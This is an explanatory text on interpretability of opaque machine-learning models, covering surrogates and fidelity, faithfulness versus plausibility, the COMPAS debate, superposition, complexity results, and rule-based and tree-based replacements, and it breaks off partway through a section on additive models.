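# Explaining Opaque AI Models, and Checking the Tools That Explain Them

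## What is a black-box model, and what counts as explaining it?

A black-box model is a computer model whose outputs people can see but whose reasoning they cannot follow, either because its owner keeps the workings secret or because they are too complicated. Banks use such models to score borrowers, hospitals use them to read scans, and American courts have used one to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. An explanation method takes a model, and usually some data, and returns an explanation of what the model does, such as a short list of rules or a ranking of the inputs by how much each one mattered.

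A good test score does not remove the need for an explanation. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, traced the demand for explanations to a gap between what developers measure and what users need. He cites a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. These patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the treatment that was keeping them alive, and testing the model on similar records would not have revealed the problem.

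### A model as a function

Seen from outside, a trained model is a function that takes an input and returns an output. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) writes it as b: X^m → Y, where m is the number of input variables and Y is the set of possible outputs. For a loan model, an input x might be one applicant's income, age and payment history, and b(x) would be "grant" or "refuse". A learning algorithm builds b from training examples with known answers. Developers then test b on examples not used in training.

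A deep neural network is a function that computes its output in stages, called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, and adds up the products. It then applies a simple operation, such as turning negative results into zero, and passes the new list to the next layer. The numbers in these intermediate lists are called activations. They change with each input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. A gradient measures how fast one number changes when another changes slightly. Training uses the gradient of the error with respect to the weights to adjust them. Many explanation methods use the gradient of the output with respect to the input to find which pixels or words the output is most sensitive to.

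### Secret models and complex models

A model may be called a black box because its function is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or merely because it is proprietary, a distinction Rudin (2018) draws in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*.

Rudin's main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a score that the company Northpointe sells to American courts and prison services as an estimate of whether a person will reoffend. Staff fill in a 137-item questionnaire, and the software returns a number from 1 to 10. The company's guide describes the violent-crime score as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest, and three subscales (violence, education and work, and past noncompliance), but omits the weights. Rudin concludes from the documentation that COMPAS would count as an interpretable model if the company published it. Northpointe has replied that every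 agency using the tool can already see its variables and scoring. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) point out in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that this does not help the person scored, since in Wisconsin a defendant's pre-sentence report carries only a notice that the calculation is proprietary. By 2020, the company was trying to make the model public under a patent.

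Publishing a deep network would do little to make it understandable. In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) give the example of ResNet, a popular image classifier at the time, which has about 50 million learned parameters (mostly weights) and uses about 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture. A list of all those parameters and operations would be a complete explanation, they note, but it is hard to make an explanation that complete and still simple enough for a person to understand.

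A model can be opaque because it is complex or because it is secret, and these problems call for different remedies. An analyst studying a complex but open model knows its input variables and can experiment on its parts, while an outsider studying a secret model may not even be able to submit test inputs. Some models are both secret and complex. Most explanation methods address complexity, but those that need only inputs and outputs also work on a secret model if its owner lets people query it.

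### Global, local, after the fact

A global explanation covers the model's behaviour on every input, while a local explanation covers one decision, such as why a bank refused a particular applicant. The distinction matters because a network too complex to summarise as a whole may still behave simply near a single input.

Explanations also differ in when they are produced. A post-hoc explanation comes from applying a method to a black box that has already been trained. A common kind is a surrogate, a simpler model trained to imitate the black box. The alternative is to use a transparent model from the start, one simple enough to read directly. Rudin gives the example of a short list of rules that a learning algorithm produced from Florida arrest data. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more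 than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. She reports that this list is as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The whole list is the global explanation, and the rule that applied to a given defendant is the local one.

"Interpretable" describes what such a list has and a network lacks, but Lipton found that researchers used the word for several different properties, often without choosing among them. Sometimes they meant that a person could step through the entire calculation in a reasonable time, which he calls simulatability. Sometimes they meant that each input, weight and step had a plain meaning (decomposability), or that the learning algorithm was well understood, for example that it provably reaches a single solution (algorithmic transparency). Others called a model interpretable if it came with post-hoc explanations, regardless of how it worked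 inside. A model can have one of these properties without another. A linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, has a well-understood learning algorithm, but nobody could work through one with many thousands of inputs in a reasonable time. Lipton concludes that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Whether a model is transparent therefore depends on its size and its inputs as well as its type.

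### Accuracy and fidelity

Both the black box and its surrogate can be scored for accuracy, the share of cases on which a model's output matches the truth. The surrogate can also be scored for fidelity, which Guidotti and colleagues define as the share of cases on which its output matches the black box's.

Suppose a black box predicts whether each of ten loan applicants will default, and it is right about eight of them. Two different surrogates each agree with the black box on nine.

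| Applicant | Truth | Black box | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 to 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | yes | no | no | no |
| 6 to 9 | no | no | no | no |
| 10 | no | yes | yes | no |
| **Right** | | **8 of 10** | **7 of 10** | **9 of 10** |
| **Agrees with black box** | | | **9 of 10** | **9 of 10** |

Surrogate A disagrees with the black box on applicant 1, where the black box was right, so it makes one more error than the black box. Surrogate B disagrees on applicant 10, where the black box was wrong, so it makes one fewer. With yes/no outputs, a single disagreement always changes the number of correct answers by one, so a surrogate with this fidelity is right on either seven or nine cases. More generally, the accuracies of the two models cannot differ by more than the share of cases on which they disagree.

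Surrogate B predicts better than A but copies the black box no more faithfully. On applicant 10, it hides a mistake that an auditor of the black box would want to find. Equal accuracy doesn't imply fidelity either. A surrogate could also be right on eight applicants but make its two errors on applicants 1 and 2, and it would then agree with the black box on only six.

### Why agreement is not enough

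Suppose the black box predicts default for anyone who has missed a payment, while surrogate A predicts it for anyone who rents. The two groups are nearly identical among these ten applicants, so fidelity is 90%. A reader of surrogate A would wrongly conclude that the bank's model penalises tenants, when it does not use housing status at all. The two models would disagree about a tenant who has never missed a payment, but the ten applicants do not include one.

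More data would help with that example, but not with the general difficulty. Two programs can agree on every possible input and still work differently. For example, one might multiply by repeated addition while the other looks the answer up in a table. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a review of how researchers test explanations of language-processing models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out that the use of fidelity assumes two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Different outputs do imply different computations, so low fidelity counts against a surrogate. But the multiplication programs show that matching outputs do not imply the same reasoning process, so high fidelity means only that one way of refuting the surrogate has failed.

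In a real case, *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, reported that the COMPAS software was biased against black defendants. As part of the evidence, the journalists fitted a linear formula to the scores, with race among its variables. Race still carried weight in the formula after they accounted for age and criminal history, and they took this as a fact about COMPAS.

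Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct the COMPAS score from the same county's data. They looked at the lowest score at each age, assuming that these scores belonged to people with nothing on record that would raise them. The company's guide implied that these points would lie on a straight line when plotted against age, but they lay on a curve. A formula that fits a straight line to a curve gets the effect of age wrong, and because age and race are correlated in the data, part of the error can appear as a weight on race. After subtracting the curved age component, Rudin and colleagues found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race. They could not prove this because only the designers know the formula. The company later replied that its guide had described the score informally.

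This does not undermine another of ProPublica's findings, that among people who did not reoffend, the software rated black defendants high-risk about twice as often as white ones. That finding comes from counting the software's outputs, so it doesn't depend on a stand-in for the formula. The doubtful step was inferring that the black box used race because a stand-in for it involved race.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

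Fidelity does not capture how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process that produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg call this faithfulness and contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was correct. Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing the words an explanation highlights with the words that human annotators highlighted, which tests whether the explanation looks like a person's reasons.

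Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system whose explanations are useful without being faithful to the model. It colours the words of a text, supposedly to show how important each was to the model. When the model is right, the system colours random content words, and when the model is wrong, it colours random punctuation marks. Users soon trust the sensible-looking explanations and distrust the silly ones, and their decisions improve even though every explanation is false. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who reads it alongside a risk score and believes that it describes the model's reasoning.

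People also cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Gilpin and colleagues pass on a related warning that human ratings favour simple descriptions and so push developers towards persuasive systems instead of transparent ones.

Researchers disagree about how faithful an explanation has to be. Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so any simpler one must be wrong somewhere, and that a user who knows one explanation in ten is wrong cannot trust the other nine. She would rename most post-hoc explanations "summaries of predictions". Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, reply that doctors rely on human experts' stated reasons even though these often fail to match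 how the experts reached a judgement. They argue that an approximation gives a doctor "functional understanding" if it lets the doctor predict how the output will change with the input. Both positions are reasonable, but for different uses. A doctor can use a good imitation of a system to learn when it is likely to flag a scan, but a defendant cannot use one to find out whether race entered the calculation. Jacovi and Goldberg consider strict faithfulness unattainable and ask for a graded measure of whether an explanation is faithful enough to use for particular models and inputs.

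### An explanation that needs explaining

Guidotti and colleagues define an explanation as an "interface" between humans and a decision maker that is both an accurate proxy of the decision maker and comprehensible to humans. Simplifying a proxy to make it comprehensible usually makes it less accurate. They also note that such definitions rest on the unstated assumption that the terms used in an explanation need no further explanation.

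The assumption can fail even in linear models, which have a reputation for being readable, though it is easy to accept for "more than three priors". Lipton points out that the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Presumably frail people are more likely both to get the vaccine and to catch flu, so a model without those variables attributes their higher risk to the vaccine. A reader could then read the positive weight correctly but wrongly conclude that vaccines cause flu.

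An explanation method adds a second object with its own assumptions and errors, so, as Rudin observes, anyone looking for a fault must troubleshoot two models instead of one. ProPublica's formula, for example, assumed linear relationships. A system trained on human-written explanations produces text that resembles them but may not describe the model, and some newer tools are neural networks as hard to interpret as the ones they explain. Users have to work out what a weight or highlighted word means and which inputs the explanation covers, and they also have to check the explanation against the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper on one of those newer tools, sets the minimum condition that such a check must be able to refute the explanation. A check that every explanation would pass is no evidence for any of them. Even a check that meets this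 condition rests on assumptions that someone has to examine.

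## Why do deep networks resist explanation?

Knowing every weight and operation in a deep network is not enough to understand it. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that nobody they know who has this information can say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell identifies three sources of opacity: secrecy, a lack of technical training among the people affected, and a mismatch between the mathematics of a very large model and the way people reason. Even an expert who has all the weights faces the mismatch. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), distinguishes knowing the algorithm a system follows (functional transparency), knowing how the code carries it out (structural transparency), and knowing what happened on one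 run, with particular data on a particular machine (run transparency). An engineer can log everything a network does to one photograph without knowing the algorithm it follows.

### Size, and the lack of a designer

Image classifiers of the 2010s, such as ResNet, typically had tens of millions of parameters. Kimi K2, an open language model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has about a trillion, which would take a person more than 31,000 years to read at one per second.

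Conventional software can also be very long, but programmers divide it into parts, each with a job and usually a name. With neural networks, people specify how models learn but not what they learn, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Training reduces a model's error, which does not depend on whether a person can interpret any single weight or activation.

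*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a language model. Multiplying every list by the same invertible matrix, and the next layer's weights by the inverse, changes the numbers in the lists but not the model's outputs. The error is therefore no lower for a version in which, say, the third number stands for plural nouns.

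### Effects that depend on other parts

In a linear model, raising one input by one always changes the output by that input's weight, so you can read each input's effect from its weight. A deep network applies an operation between layers, such as turning negative results into zero, so raising the same input by one can change the output by different amounts.

Suppose a unit takes two inputs a and b, each 0 or 1, and outputs max(0, a + b − 1). It outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Changing a from 0 to 1 has no effect when b is 0 and raises the output by 1 when b is 1, so no single number describes the effect of a. If both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 lowers the output to 0. Each input then appears responsible for the whole output, and the two contributions add up to 2 even though the output is only 1.

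Real networks chain such units over many layers. Testing every on/off combination of just 30 components would take more than a billion runs.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, found this kind of interaction in a small language model trained on Python code. The model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early layer computes one number that marks the position of any opening quotation mark and another whose sign distinguishes single from double. A later component uses the first number to select an earlier position and copies the second number from there. So the effect of each number on the answer depends on the other.

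### Neurons with several meanings

A neuron is one unit in a layer and produces one of the layer's activations. The simplest way to understand a network would be to find out what each neuron responds to. This works for some neurons, such as those in image classifiers that respond to curves. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

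The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in activation space that represents some property of the input, and the layer has one dimension for each activation. Two features can share a plane without interfering if their directions are at right angles. A third feature can be added to the plane, but it will interfere with at least one of the others.

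Suppose it stores features A, B and C as three arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−½, √3/2), C = (−½, −√3/2)

The network stores an input by adding up the arrows of the features that are present. It reads a feature by multiplying the stored pair of numbers by that feature's arrow, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the two products. When only A is present, reading A gives 1, and reading B gives 1 × (−½) + 0 × √3/2 = −½, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −½. Any other feature that is present therefore lowers a feature's reading by half of that other feature's value. Setting negative readings to zero removes this interference, but only if one feature is present at a time.

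| Features present | Stored numbers | Readings of A, B, C | After negatives become zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are present, both readings are half what they should be. When all three are present, they cancel, and the network represents the input as if it had none of them. The scheme is useful only if the features are rare. If the features occur independently and each is present in 5% of inputs, two or more occur together in fewer than 1% of inputs, but if each is present in half of inputs, two or more occur together in half of them.

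The table also shows why single activations are hard to interpret. The first stored number is 1 when only A is present and −½ when only B or only C is present, so it varies with all three features and cannot be used to tell B from C.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. Their toy network compresses a list x of n features into m numbers, h = Wx, where m is smaller than n. It then computes an estimate of the original list, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). ReLU turns negatives into zero, b is a list of learned offsets, and column i of the matrix W is the arrow for feature i. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

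With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how often they were zero. When they were rarely zero, it stored only the two most important. When they were zero 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, because it had no way to filter out the interference.

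The number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a layer with thousands of dimensions can hold far more of them than a plane can. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a real network may be a noisy imitation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. If so, separating the features would make each part clearer but leave more parts to study. Researchers attempt this separation with sparse autoencoders, which a later section describes.

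The toy model shows that superposition can happen, but its makers say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks. A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. For example, a network could store two features in two dimensions at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though each feature could have had its own neuron.

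### Several routes to one answer

A network may compute the same thing in more than one place. Suppose a unit outputs the larger of a and b, and both are 1. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, so someone who tests them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though removing both would bring the output to zero. Other parts of the network can also compensate when one is removed, which further complicates such tests.

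Ordinary training does not penalise redundant pathways. Gao and colleagues trained their models with most weights forced to zero, partly to discourage the use of more neurons than necessary, and still found duplication. In one model, three channels all signalled an opening bracket. The researchers merged some apparently redundant components by hand to simplify their account, but they warn that merging can hide superposition if the components only look alike.

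How common redundancy is in large networks is an empirical question, but detecting it can be computationally hard. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method exists in general for checking whether a network's output on one input stays the same when any k neurons are removed from a chosen set. The check becomes feasible if the set is small.

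### Cues that people do not use

Even a clean feature may not correspond to anything people have a word for. Adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong, gave early evidence of this. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a pattern too faint for people to see to a photograph that a network had classified as a panda with 58% confidence. The network then classified the altered photograph as a gibbon with 99% confidence.

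Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that these invisible patterns carry real information about the classes. They altered training images so that an existing network assigned each one to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the images to match. To a person, nearly all the labels were now wrong. A new network trained only on these images still got 63% of ordinary, correctly labelled test images right, compared with 10% for guessing. An explanation in terms of ears and fur would leave out part of what such a network uses. Elhage and colleagues report preliminary evidence that superposition also contributes to adversarial examples, because interference lets an attacker disturb one feature through others.

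A network can also learn its training data without general cues. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) replaced the labels of a standard image collection with random ones, so that no rule connected the images to their labels. Standard image networks still learned the assigned label for every training image, but did no better than chance on new images. They learned the training labels even when the researchers replaced the images with random noise.

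The networks must have stored the answers case by case, and the only accurate explanation of such a model is the list of cases. Networks trained on real labels do not necessarily do the same, since they perform well on new images, but a perfect score on the training data is no evidence that a network has learned a rule.

### What is provably hard to compute

Some explanations are simple to state but take a great deal of computation to find. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared how hard it is to answer the same questions about different types of model, all with yes/no inputs and a yes/no output. In the table below, "easy" means that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The other entries are classes of problem that computer scientists believe no method can solve that quickly.

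| Question | Decision tree | Single linear unit | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to this input that would flip the decision? | easy | easy | NP-complete |
| Does this set of input values guarantee the decision, whatever the others are? | easy | easy | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set that guarantees it? | NP-complete | easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give "yes"? | easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

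Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are thought to be harder than NP-complete ones. The network is never easier than the other two models, which fits the common view that networks are harder to interpret. The table gives no overall ranking of trees and linear units, because the smallest guaranteeing set is hard to find for a tree and counting is hard for a linear unit. Counting is less of a problem for the linear unit than the table suggests, since a good approximation is quick to compute. Under standard assumptions, no such quick approximation exists for networks.

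The hardness comes from the interactions described above. The unit max(0, a + b − 1) is an AND gate, and similar units make OR and NOT gates, so a network can reproduce any logical circuit. A general method for explaining networks would therefore have to solve the hard problems that people can write as circuits. Barceló and colleagues also showed that the smallest change is strictly harder to find in networks with 36 layers than in networks with 6, if the weights have few digits and a further assumption from complexity theory holds.

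*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) shows that questions about a whole model can be easier than questions about one decision. It relaxes the guarantee so that a set of inputs has to fix the decision only with some chosen probability. Suppose a bank refuses only people who rent and have no savings. Half of all applicants rent and half, independently, have savings. One applicant rents and has savings, so the bank approves them. An observer who knows nothing about this applicant would put the chance of approval at three quarters. Learning that the applicant rents lowers it to one half, and then learning about the savings raises it to certainty. Because an added fact can make the prediction worse, a search that adds or removes one fact at a time can go wrong.

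However, extra facts never make the prediction worse on average across all applicants. An algorithm can therefore discard inputs one by one until it can discard no more. On a fixed set of data, this works efficiently for any model, including a deep network. The remaining inputs together usually determine the bank's decisions, but they may not be the ones that determined the decision for a particular applicant.

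Adolfi and colleagues extended the analysis to circuits, which are subsets of a network's internal components said to carry out one behaviour. Finding a circuit below a given size that reproduces the network's output on one input is NP-complete, and requiring it to work on all inputs makes the problem Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be approximately the smallest.

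An efficient algorithm can find a looser kind of circuit, which reproduces the output on one input and contains at least one necessary neuron, but may also contain any number of unnecessary ones. Adolfi and colleagues argue that common circuit-finding programs, which remove components one at a time, are suited to finding these looser circuits. That would explain why these programs' circuits often contain unnecessary parts and fail on new inputs.

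All these results concern the worst case. Trained networks might have some structure that makes them easier to explain than the hardest possible networks. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this but think the experimental evidence so far points against it.

### Is there a short description to find?

Researchers disagree about whether a trained network contains a compact algorithm that people could read with the right tools. Lillicrap and Kording doubt it. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that the best short description available consists of the network's architecture, its learning rule, its measure of error and a reference to the training data.

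They argue that a network is hard to explain when what it has learned can't be compressed into a few rules. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found such a list for the board game Go, where any small set of rules leaves a great deal to learn. They expect recognising objects or using language to be like Go, because most of what a network needs to know comes from a complicated world. People know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and no notation can make a long list of such facts short.

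Evidence that networks learn compact algorithms comes from small models. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that a researcher discovered grokking after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. In grokking, a network that has apparently only memorised its training examples suddenly begins to answer new ones correctly. Measures of its internal complexity typically fall at the same time, which suggests that a shorter general method has replaced the memorised cases.

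Gao and colleagues went further and read such methods directly. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Across 20 simple programming tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that long lists would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full model made these mistakes, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

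Correctly predicting an unexpected failure is good evidence that the researchers had found the real algorithm. But they chose the three circuits because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day to study by hand. A network could contain 10,000 such circuits, each readable, and still have no short overall description. At a day each, one person would need about 40 working years to read them all. The two camps therefore disagree less than they seem to, since one has evidence about single behaviours and the other is arguing about whole networks.

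The recipe has a limitation too. It describes how a network came about, so it cannot tell a defendant whether race entered a calculation.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not then know all its relevant elements. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes knowing them impossible. Lillicrap and Kording make a good case that large networks are opaque to people now, but do not claim to have shown that the networks are essentially opaque. They allow that people may one day understand an image classifier, that someone may prove this impossible, or that only a more capable intelligence could understand one. The complexity results are relevant to the last possibility because they limit machines as well as people.

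### Are larger models harder to read?

Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. Measurements of single neurons are more mixed. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) randomly sampled 1,000 neurons from each of six sizes of language model, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and found that neurons with a single clear meaning became less prominent as the models grew. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cites conflicting results, with one study in which reducing such neurons improved performance and another in which they became more common as a model's capacity increased.

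In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile some of this. They looked for neurons that respond to the same inputs in independently trained models, using language models of up to 30 billion parameters. Models with ten times as many neurons had only about three to five times as many shared ones. The shared neurons also became more selective as models grew, while the rest still responded to a mix of inputs. One shared neuron responded so specifically to JavaScript that sorting a mixed collection of code by its activation recovered the JavaScript almost perfectly. Untrained networks had few shared neurons and showed no such trend.

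Larger models thus contain more readable neurons in total, but these make up a smaller share of all their neurons. However, the measures of selectivity are indirect, and a model's computation also depends on combinations of neurons, which this method does not examine.

The trend looks better in models built to be readable. Gao and colleagues found that making their sparse models wider improved the trade-off between ability and readability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. But sparse models are very inefficient to train, and Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

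*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a different design that forces a model to represent its inputs through concepts people can understand. Four measures of readability improved as the developers used more computing power for training, and they applied the design to a model with 8 billion parameters. The developers defined those measures themselves, so better scores may not mean that other people would find the model easier to understand.

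## How can an opaque model be copied or replaced by a readable one?

A readable model can copy a black box or replace it. A copy, called a surrogate, explains decisions that the black box still makes, so its explanations are only as accurate as its imitation of the black box. A transparent model replaces the black box and makes the decisions itself, though its decisions may be worse than the black box's.

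### The 2018 classification

The 2018 survey by Guidotti and colleagues covers 54 methods, all for classifiers, models that assign each input one of a fixed set of labels. Forty work only on tables, and the others handle images, text or any kind of data. The survey sorts the methods by the problem they solve, the form of explanation, the type of black box and the type of data.

The four problems differ in what the analyst starts with and what the analyst wants to obtain. In the table below, b is the black box, D is a set of examples, f is an explanation method, and c is a model that people can understand.

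| Problem | What the analyst gets | Notation | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model explanation | a readable model that imitates the black box on all inputs | f(b, D) = c, global | 22 |
| Outcome explanation | the reasons for one decision | f(b, D) = c, local | 7 |
| Inspection | a chart or text showing some aspect of the black box's behaviour | f(b, D) = v, a display | 13 |
| Transparent design | a readable model trained without any black box | L(D) = c, where L is a learning algorithm | 12 |

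Explanations come in eight forms. Decision trees, decision rules and prototypes (typical examples) can themselves serve as models. Feature importance gives each input variable a weight, and a saliency mask highlights the pixels or words that mattered most. Sensitivity analysis measures how the output varies with the inputs, and partial dependence plots chart that relationship for a few input variables. Neuron activation displays show which neurons respond to an input.

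### Copying a network with a decision tree

Global surrogates are older than modern deep learning. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presented Trepan, a program that turns a trained neural network into a decision tree. A decision tree is a branching series of questions about the input that ends in a decision.

Ordinary tree-learning programs run short of data. Each question divides the examples among its branches, so the questions near the bottom of the tree rest on only a few. Trepan avoids this by using the network as an oracle, which means that it can make up new cases and have the network label them. It works as follows:

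1. Trepan runs every training example through the network and replaces the true label with the network's answer. The tree therefore learns to match the network, including its mistakes.
2. It starts with a single node and repeatedly picks a node to split, choosing the one with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A node with a reach of 40% and a fidelity of 90% scores 0.04. One with a reach of 10% and a fidelity of 50% scores 0.05, so Trepan would split it first.
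3. It gathers at least 1,000 cases that fit all the answers on the path to that node. If the training data contain too few, it generates more by drawing a random value for each variable, following how often the values occur in the training data.
4. It finds the yes/no question that best separates the network's answers. It then tries to extend this into an "m-of-n" question, such as whether at least two of three conditions hold.
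5. It stops splitting a node once it is 95% confident that the network gives the same answer to at least 95% of the inputs that arrive there. It stops altogether when the tree reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions.

They tested Trepan on four tasks and compared it with C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from the data.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Trepan fidelity |
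|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

Decision trees that learned from the network's answers were more accurate and had fewer questions than trees that learned from the true answers. For protein-coding DNA, Trepan's trees, which learned from the network, averaged 10 questions, while C4.5's, which learned from the true answers, averaged 155.

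Trepan's trees hid the network's mistakes on promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins, as surrogate B did in the loan example. Because the task has only two possible answers, the figures in the table imply that the trees were right on about 60% of the cases the network got wrong. Anyone using the trees to find the network's faults would have missed most of its errors.

Another weakness is that Trepan invents cases by drawing each variable separately, so it can produce combinations that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. The tree may then use some of its few splits to match the network's predictions for impossible people. Similarly, Guidotti and colleagues say that because adversarial examples can fool deep networks, methods for images and text should in theory not rely on completely random alterations, although some do.

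### Querying the model or using its internals

Trepan doesn't use the network's weights, so it could copy any other classifier in the same way. Researchers call such methods pedagogical, in contrast to decompositional methods, which use the black box's internal structure.

A model's internal structure helps in building a readable replacement when parts of that structure are already readable. A random forest, for example, makes predictions by combining hundreds of decision trees, many of which differ in only a few places. Guidotti and colleagues describe a method that groups similar trees and shows the user one typical tree from each group. The method does not work for neural networks because they contain no trees.

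Both approaches can also produce rules. One of Craven's earlier programs looked for an input that its rules did not cover, obtained the network's label for it, and wrote a new rule from that case. Some decompositional programs instead treated each hidden neuron as an on/off switch and wrote rules for the neurons. According to Craven and Shavlik, this usually produced far too many rules to understand. A later program, RxREN, combines the two approaches. It removes the input neurons that matter little, finds the range of values that each remaining input takes for each class, and writes these ranges as rules.

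A set of short rules can still be hard to read. Two rules in an unordered set can give conflicting answers for the same person. An ordered list avoids this by using the first rule that applies, but then the fifth rule applies only if its condition holds and none of the previous four conditions do.

### Training a readable model from the start

Rule lists can also replace the black box. *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (2015) introduced Bayesian rule lists, which begin with a large stock of candidate if-then rules found in the data. The program then looks for ordered lists d with a high posterior probability:

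p(d | data) ∝ p(data | d) × p(d)

The term p(data | d) is high when the list fits the training data well. The designers choose p(d), the prior, to favour lists of a readable length. Because the program only selects and orders ready-made rules, it has far fewer possibilities to search than if it also had to generate them. The paper reports that its lists for predicting strokes are more accurate than CHADS₂, a points score that doctors already use, and as interpretable.

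The three-rule list for predicting arrests, described earlier, came from a related program called CORELS. It minimises the error rate plus λ times the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Rudin reports that CORELS found the best possible list for the Florida data in under a minute. She warns that older programs, which add conditions one at a time without reconsidering the whole, can use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate.

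Additive models are another kind of transparent model. They give each input variable its own function and add up the results:

score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

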